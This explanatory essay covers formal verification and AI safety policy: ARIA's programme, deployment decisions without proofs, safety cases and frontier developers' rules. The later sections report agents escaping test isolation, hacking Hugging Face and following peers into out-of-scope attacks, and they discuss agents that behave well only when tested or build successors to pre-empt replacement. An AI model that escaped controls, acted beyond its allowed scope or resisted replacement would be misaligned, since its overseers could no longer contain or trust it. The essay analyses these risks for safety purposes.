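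The plan also had a political aim. Ammann explains that ARIA wanted to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, by showing that AI could bring economic benefits under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues had argued that such guarantees could help parties cooperate even if they don't trust each other, since each could check the same proof, and compared this to the role of verification in nuclear treaties.

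#### The change of course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities the programme needed without its help, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant.

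ARIA later also cancelled the next funding round for physical applications, but let existing projects finish. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a much less risky way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. This depended on companies not making AI with dangerous uses openly available, and ARIA concluded that they had done so.

Ammann then took over as director and published a new thesis for the programme in May 2026. Under it, the programme redirects the 18 million pounds to tools that help large numbers of AI agents write and check formal proofs. She thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

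She also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the specifications and assumptions will become the main things people have to trust. Some of the new tools are therefore meant to help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Such a tool might prompt a grid operator to ask where the power stations get their gas.

Some evidence already supports formal verification in cybersecurity. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, security testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter, and verified components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood them. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2026) makes a fairly modest case for extending this work, arguing that if proofs remove many software weaknesses, defenders can concentrate on the rest.

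By late November 2026, ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is accepting further proposals, and it requires researchers to state each proof's assumptions and the kinds of attack it covers. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will try to break each verified system, which can reveal false assumptions.

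ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing quickly and cyber defence is urgent, so its decision isn't evidence that physical guarantees are impossible. The programme will now test the approach first on software, where world models are easiest to write. Its later goals still include energy grids, transport and medical devices. For these, Ammann describes a design much like the one from 2024, in which a certificate covers the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

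Work on physical applications continues on a smaller scale. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. It is now working with companies to build and test AI systems that would get more drugs delivered on time. The programme is due to end in 2027.

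## What should happen when no proof of safety can be found?

An owner can be right to hold back an AI system that nobody has managed to prove safe, even though the missing proof doesn't show that the system is dangerous. The decision depends on how often proofs succeed for safe systems of the same kind, and on how much harm an unsafe one could do. Developers of the most capable models release them without proof, once tests, monitoring and other safeguards convince their own reviewers that the risk is low enough.

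### Proved, refuted or undetermined

A search for a proof can end with a proof that the system satisfies its specification, a case in which the system violates it, or neither. The winner of the 2026 verification competition left 209 of 3,373 problems undetermined.

An undetermined result can have several causes:

- The prover may be too weak. Interval arithmetic, for example, could not prove a bound of 1.5 on a small network whose output never exceeds 1.
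- The property may be true but have no proof from the axioms the prover uses.
- The system may have a fault that nobody has found yet.

Whatever the reason no proof was found, the owner sees only that the prover ran out of time, though the step where it got stuck may help an engineer find the cause.

A counterexample needs checking too, because it shows only that the system violates the specification in the model. If the model lets sellers charge more than they quote, the purchasing agent can exceed its 100-pound limit in the model, even if the real sellers never overcharge.

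### What a failed search reveals

In an invented example, an owner considers a system 90 per cent likely to be safe. The prover finds a proof for 60 per cent of safe systems and never for an unsafe one. A safe system brings a benefit of 1, and an unsafe one causes harm of 5.

Out of 100 such systems, 90 are safe and 10 are not. The prover finds proofs for 54 of the safe ones, which leaves 36 safe and 10 unsafe systems without a proof. After a failed search, the probability that the system is safe is therefore

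> 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.10) = 0.36 / 0.46 ≈ 78 per cent.

Deploying is worthwhile if the odds of safety are better than 5 to 1. Before the search for a proof, they were 9 to 1, and deploying had an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. After the search fails, they are 3.6 to 1, and the expected value is about −0.3. The owner should now not deploy the system, although it is still probably safe.

A failed search lowers the odds much less if the prover rarely succeeds anyway:

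| Share of safe systems the prover can prove safe | Odds of safety after a failed search | Probability of safety | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 to 1 | 90% | Yes |
| 30% | 6.3 to 1 | 86% | Yes |
| 60% | 3.6 to 1 | 78% | No |
| 95% | 0.45 to 1 | 31% | No |

With these costs, the decision changes when the prover can prove the safety of more than about 44 per cent of safe systems. Nobody has proved a broad safety property of a leading language model, so another failed attempt belongs in the first row and gives the owner almost no evidence about whether the model is safe.

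In the same example, a rule of "no proof, no deployment" makes sense if the prover succeeds on enough of the safe systems. Deploying all 100 systems is worth 90 − 50 = 40. Deploying only the ones with proofs is worth 54 if the prover succeeds on 60 per cent of safe systems, but only 0.9 if it succeeds on 1 per cent.

The decision changes if an unsafe system would do 1,000 times as much harm as a safe one would do good. The odds of safety must then be above 1,000 to 1, so odds of 9 to 1 are far too low, and the owner should hold the system back even before anyone looks for a proof. Even a proof may not be enough. If a gap in the specification lets 2 per cent of unsafe systems satisfy it, and the prover proves that they do, the odds of safety after a successful proof are 0.54 to 0.002, or 270 to 1, which is still too low.

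An owner can also reduce the harm an unsafe system would do, instead of raising the odds that the system is safe. If a lower spending limit cuts that harm from five times the benefit to three times, odds of 3.6 to 1 that the system is safe are good enough to deploy it.

These calculations treat the system as a random draw from a group, which may be wrong if an untrusted AI wrote the code. If the AI writes a program for a routine purchase and the program's safety depends on an open problem in mathematics, the failure to find a proof is much stronger evidence of a fault than the table suggests. The owner can refuse the program and ask for a simpler one that does the same job.

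### Admitting programs without judging them all

A gatekeeper that lets programs run only after a check doesn't need to find out whether every program is safe. Pérez-Acle, who proved that no system of certificates can cover all the safe programs, also worked out what a gatekeeper can still guarantee. His *admission theorem* uses three sets:

- P contains every program that obeys the rule.
- O contains the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, all of which obey the rule.
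- A contains the programs that it actually admits.

The gatekeeper works correctly if O ⊆ A ⊆ P, where O is the set of programs it must admit, A is the set it does admit, and P is the set that doesn't break the rule. It can admit or reject programs that are in P but not in O.

By the theorem, a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some set between O and P is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a program belongs to it. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, the set only has to be confirmable. The proof is that the programs a successful gatekeeper admits form such a set, and any algorithm for such a set can serve as the gatekeeper. When O and P are the same, this restates an earlier result by Kevin Hamlen, Greg Morrisett and Fred Schneider. Pérez-Acle extends it by allowing a gap between what the gatekeeper must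 admit and what it may admit.

Suppose an office must run every program that is a plain list of purchases from its catalogue, with no loops and a total price of at most 100 pounds. The gatekeeper can check whether a program qualifies by reading the list and adding up the prices. It refuses every program with a loop, including many safe ones, but still accepts every program the office must run. The Linux operating system has a gatekeeper of this kind, the eBPF verifier, which admits extensions to the kernel only if it can prove them safe.

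A simple check can reject many harmless programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a very small kind and admitted only those that didn't contain the forbidden operation. This check admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. A better check would admit more, since an algorithm can classify machines this small exactly.

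The theorem doesn't help an owner who has to admit every safe program, because the set of all safe programs isn't confirmable. It also doesn't determine what belongs in O. A bank that has no obligation to let anyone run code can leave O empty and refuse every program. A government that bans all unproven AI systems in effect does the same, and its critics reply that some useful systems without proofs belong in O.

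### Who should carry the burden of proof

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, take one of the strictest positions. They propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods, and strictly control the resources needed to build them. An agent that plans this way has an incentive to deceive people and evade their control if this helps it reach its goal. The same incentive can lead it to behave well during a test, so they expect tests to miss the danger in sufficiently capable agents.

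In the earlier example, a test that both safe and unsafe systems always pass leaves the odds at 9 to 1. Cohen and colleagues need to show only that nobody can collect the evidence that would raise the odds enough, not that a particular agent is dangerous. Their case is weaker for agents that can't recognise a test or that could do little harm.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) also puts the burden on developers but would let them meet it by testing. Regulators would set standard levels of agency and require tests before release, much like crash tests for cars, to check that an agent under attack stays controllable and within its level. This would catch agents that are easy to hijack. Unlike a car, however, an agent might detect the test and behave more carefully during it, so testing doesn't resolve Cohen and colleagues' concern.

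Any ban also needs a way to decide which agents it covers. Some proposals use the amount of computing power that went into training. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that training compute may be a misleading criterion, because agents that reason and plan while they run can use very different amounts of computation after training. It proposes regulating agents by how far they operate without human involvement.

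In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed a standard called *affirmative safety*. Developers of high-risk AI systems would have to show that their activities keep the risks below an agreed threshold, and regulators wouldn't have to show that the systems are dangerous. A proof would count as evidence, but so would tests, limits on what the system can do, and how the company is run.

MIRI, which published much of the early work on the Löbian obstacle, wants all AI development to stop until researchers have solved the alignment problem. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, replies that this treats alignment as something people can solve once and for all. In one of his examples, an AI helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. A new pathogen then appears that relies on a closely related kind of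 binding, and the same ability could now help someone make the pathogen more dangerous. A safety proof that relied on the earlier state of biology would no longer apply, even though the AI had not changed.

Großmann also points out that courts judge negligence by what people could have known at the time. The same standard suits decisions about deployment. In the invented example, an owner who holds back all 46 systems without proofs isn't wrong to do so just because 36 of them are safe.

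#### Objections to demanding proof

A strict requirement for proof would keep every current chatbot off the market, and people would lose whatever good these systems do. This is a strong objection when mistakes are small and people can correct them. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science in which the company learns from "iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". A developer can release a limited system and fix what goes wrong, which gradually makes later systems more likely to be safe. But this works only if the developer notices failures and can recover from them, so it offers no protection against a first failure that nobody can undo.

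Another objection is that careful developers would wait while careless ones went ahead. Suppose a careful developer's system is 78 per cent likely to be safe and a rival's is 70 per cent likely. Using the earlier figures, the expected value of deployment is about −0.3 for the careful developer's system and −0.8 for the rival's. If customers will use exactly one of them, the careful developer does less damage by releasing its system than by leaving the market to the rival. If the rival releases its system anyway and finds just as many customers, a second release adds to the harm. Developers who use this argument therefore need to show that their product would replace a worse one.

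According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that a company holding back alone can lose ground. A rule that binds every developer avoids this problem. OpenAI has called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with each developer having to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing a limit. It wants the first check to be about how well people can monitor a model, but hasn't said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass. ARIA now considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than it once did.

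### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that such reports are already common in aviation and nuclear power, and recommends them for the most capable AI models, whether companies adopt them voluntarily or governments require them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the standard as "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context", which is much weaker than safe in every case a formal model covers.

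A safety case can contain a proof and also deal with what the proof leaves out. Suppose an owner wants to establish that the purchasing agent will cost at most 100 pounds in its first month. The argument might have four parts, with invented estimates of the chance that each is wrong:

| Claim | Evidence | Chance it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The payment code never approves more than 100 pounds in total | A checked proof | Close to 0 |
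| The computer runs the code as written | Tests and the record of similar machines | 0.1% |
| The agent has no other way to spend money | A search of its passwords and permissions | 1% |
| Sellers charge what they quote | Contracts and past bank statements | 2% |

The agent can exceed the limit only if at least one claim is wrong, so the probability that it does is at most the sum of the probabilities in the table, 3.1 per cent. This holds whether or not the mistakes are related. A second proof checker would barely reduce the total, but asking the bank to block any payment above the quoted price could remove most of it.

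No proof checker can confirm that these four claims are all the owner needs, or that 2 per cent is a fair estimate. People have to judge that, and they may want the answer to be yes. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise, because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was safe after 30 years of successful flying. A company that has already announced a model's launch date is under similar pressure to assume that the model is safe.

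OpenAI says it is working towards safety cases but hasn't reached them. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the most capable models. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

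### What developers and laws require

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the company's current rules, which divide a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI says it has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that stronger requirements for evidence slow its releases.

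OpenAI's safety rules rely on different evidence at each stage of a model's development. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains models without internet access, behind three layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether the model follows its intended behaviour and whether monitors can detect it if it doesn't, partly by replaying records of past coding work. Before public release, outside groups also test the most capable models.

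OpenAI tightened these rules after a failure in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 20 September, another research model exploited a badly configured network service to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

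A new OpenAI system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If the system itself fails, output from the most capable research models also stops. This is a good way to handle an undetermined case, because the models can't continue when nobody knows whether the safeguard is working. OpenAI doesn't claim that its isolation of the models is impossible to break.

These rules rely heavily on people to judge whether a risk is small enough, whereas a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. For "Critical" capability, it requires such safeguards during development too. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how an internal group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards,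 estimates the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can reject that recommendation, though a board committee oversees their decisions.

Following the rules can still be costly. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes substantial costs and delays from the security work that followed. OpenAI paused a major training run without proof that the model was dangerous.

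Companies can also change their rules. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three early safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all three set conditions for halting development or deployment if the developer's safeguards proved insufficient. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company's promise to wait for better evidence gives little assurance if the company can withdraw it when waiting becomes expensive.

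None of these rules requires a formal proof, and neither do the two main laws that apply to such models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces serious risks under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's AI Act. The California law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The European law requires them to evaluate their models, including by attacking them, and to reduce the risks they find. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's agents escaped from test environments in at least 80 incidents. EconoTimes reports that the state wants a court to order safeguards.

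Outside AI, the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure computer products, requires a formally verified design at its highest level. Few products reach that level, and those that do are small and specialised.

### When the AI has to decide

An AI system that can build a more capable successor faces a similar decision. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that such a system would often have good reason not to improve itself. If it can't make sure that the successor shares its goals, the successor threatens those goals in the same way that a highly capable AI threatens people. Many accounts of the dangers of AI assume instead that the system would improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

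His example is an AI that makes paper clips. It builds a more capable AI to collect steel, and the new system starts to dismantle the hardware the first one runs on. Copying the original goal into the new system may not solve the problem. If the goal counts only the paper clips that a system makes itself, a successor with the same wording in its goal competes with its creator for steel.

The first AI could instead connect both systems to a shared count of paper clips. But training may have given it goals that differ from the one its designers wrote down. For instance, it may have come to value collecting steel for its own sake, while the successor discovers that aluminium is cheaper. To pass on its actual goals, the first AI would need to find them in its own network, a problem human researchers haven't solved either.

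Salib considers the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor. An AI that gains the first ability before the second may improve itself without knowing the risk. He thinks it more likely that AIs will recognise the risk early, since people already do, and learn to align successors much later. He therefore predicts progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, if the AIs get to decide. People still decide which models to train, so continued progress since 2024 doesn't test this prediction.

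The economist Joshua Gans had made a related argument with formal models. Salib notes that Gans assumed both that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower systems that specialise in gaining power and that it couldn't solve the alignment problem. Salib doesn't rely on the first assumption, and he allows that the second may stop being true.

#### Why an AI might build one anyway

An AI may have reason to build a successor that it can't verify. Suppose the AI expects to achieve 1 unit of its goal by carrying on as it is, while a successor would achieve 3 units if it shared the goal and none if it didn't. Building the successor is then worthwhile if the probability that it shares the goal is above one third. If the AI expects its owner to replace it soon, and so expects to achieve only half a unit by carrying on, the threshold falls to one sixth. An AI that expects to be replaced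 may therefore accept a successor that it would otherwise reject.

Critics also reply that an AI can become more capable without designing a new mind. It could use faster processors, gather better information, or train narrow tools for particular jobs. It could also run temporary copies of itself and delete them after each task, or make small changes and keep a backup. Salib accepts that some improvements carry less risk, but expects them to bring smaller gains. He adds that a backup may not help, because a version whose goals have changed would have no reason to restore the old ones. His answer is good for large changes to the network but much less convincing for a faster processor, and many small gains could add up.

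Even if every AI preferred to wait, each might go ahead for fear that another would do so first. Salib suggests that AIs could solve this problem more easily than people could, and cites work in algorithmic game theory. For example, if two programs can read each other's code, each can promise to hold back as long as the other's code shows that it will too. But each AI must then be able to predict the other's behavior from its code. Neural networks that can't verify their own successors will probably find it just as hard to verify each other.

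There is also some evidence, from a case of hacking rather than building a successor, that recognising a problem doesn't always stop an AI. Großmann quotes from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which one of OpenAI's agents noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task. It went along with the other agents anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

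An owner has little reason to rely on an AI's caution about successors, because that caution protects the AI's goals, whatever they are. An AI with the wrong goals loses its reason to wait once it learns how to pass them on reliably, which is when the owner most needs it to wait. A gate that blocks every successor until the owner approves it doesn't depend on the AI's goals, as long as the AI can't get around the gate.
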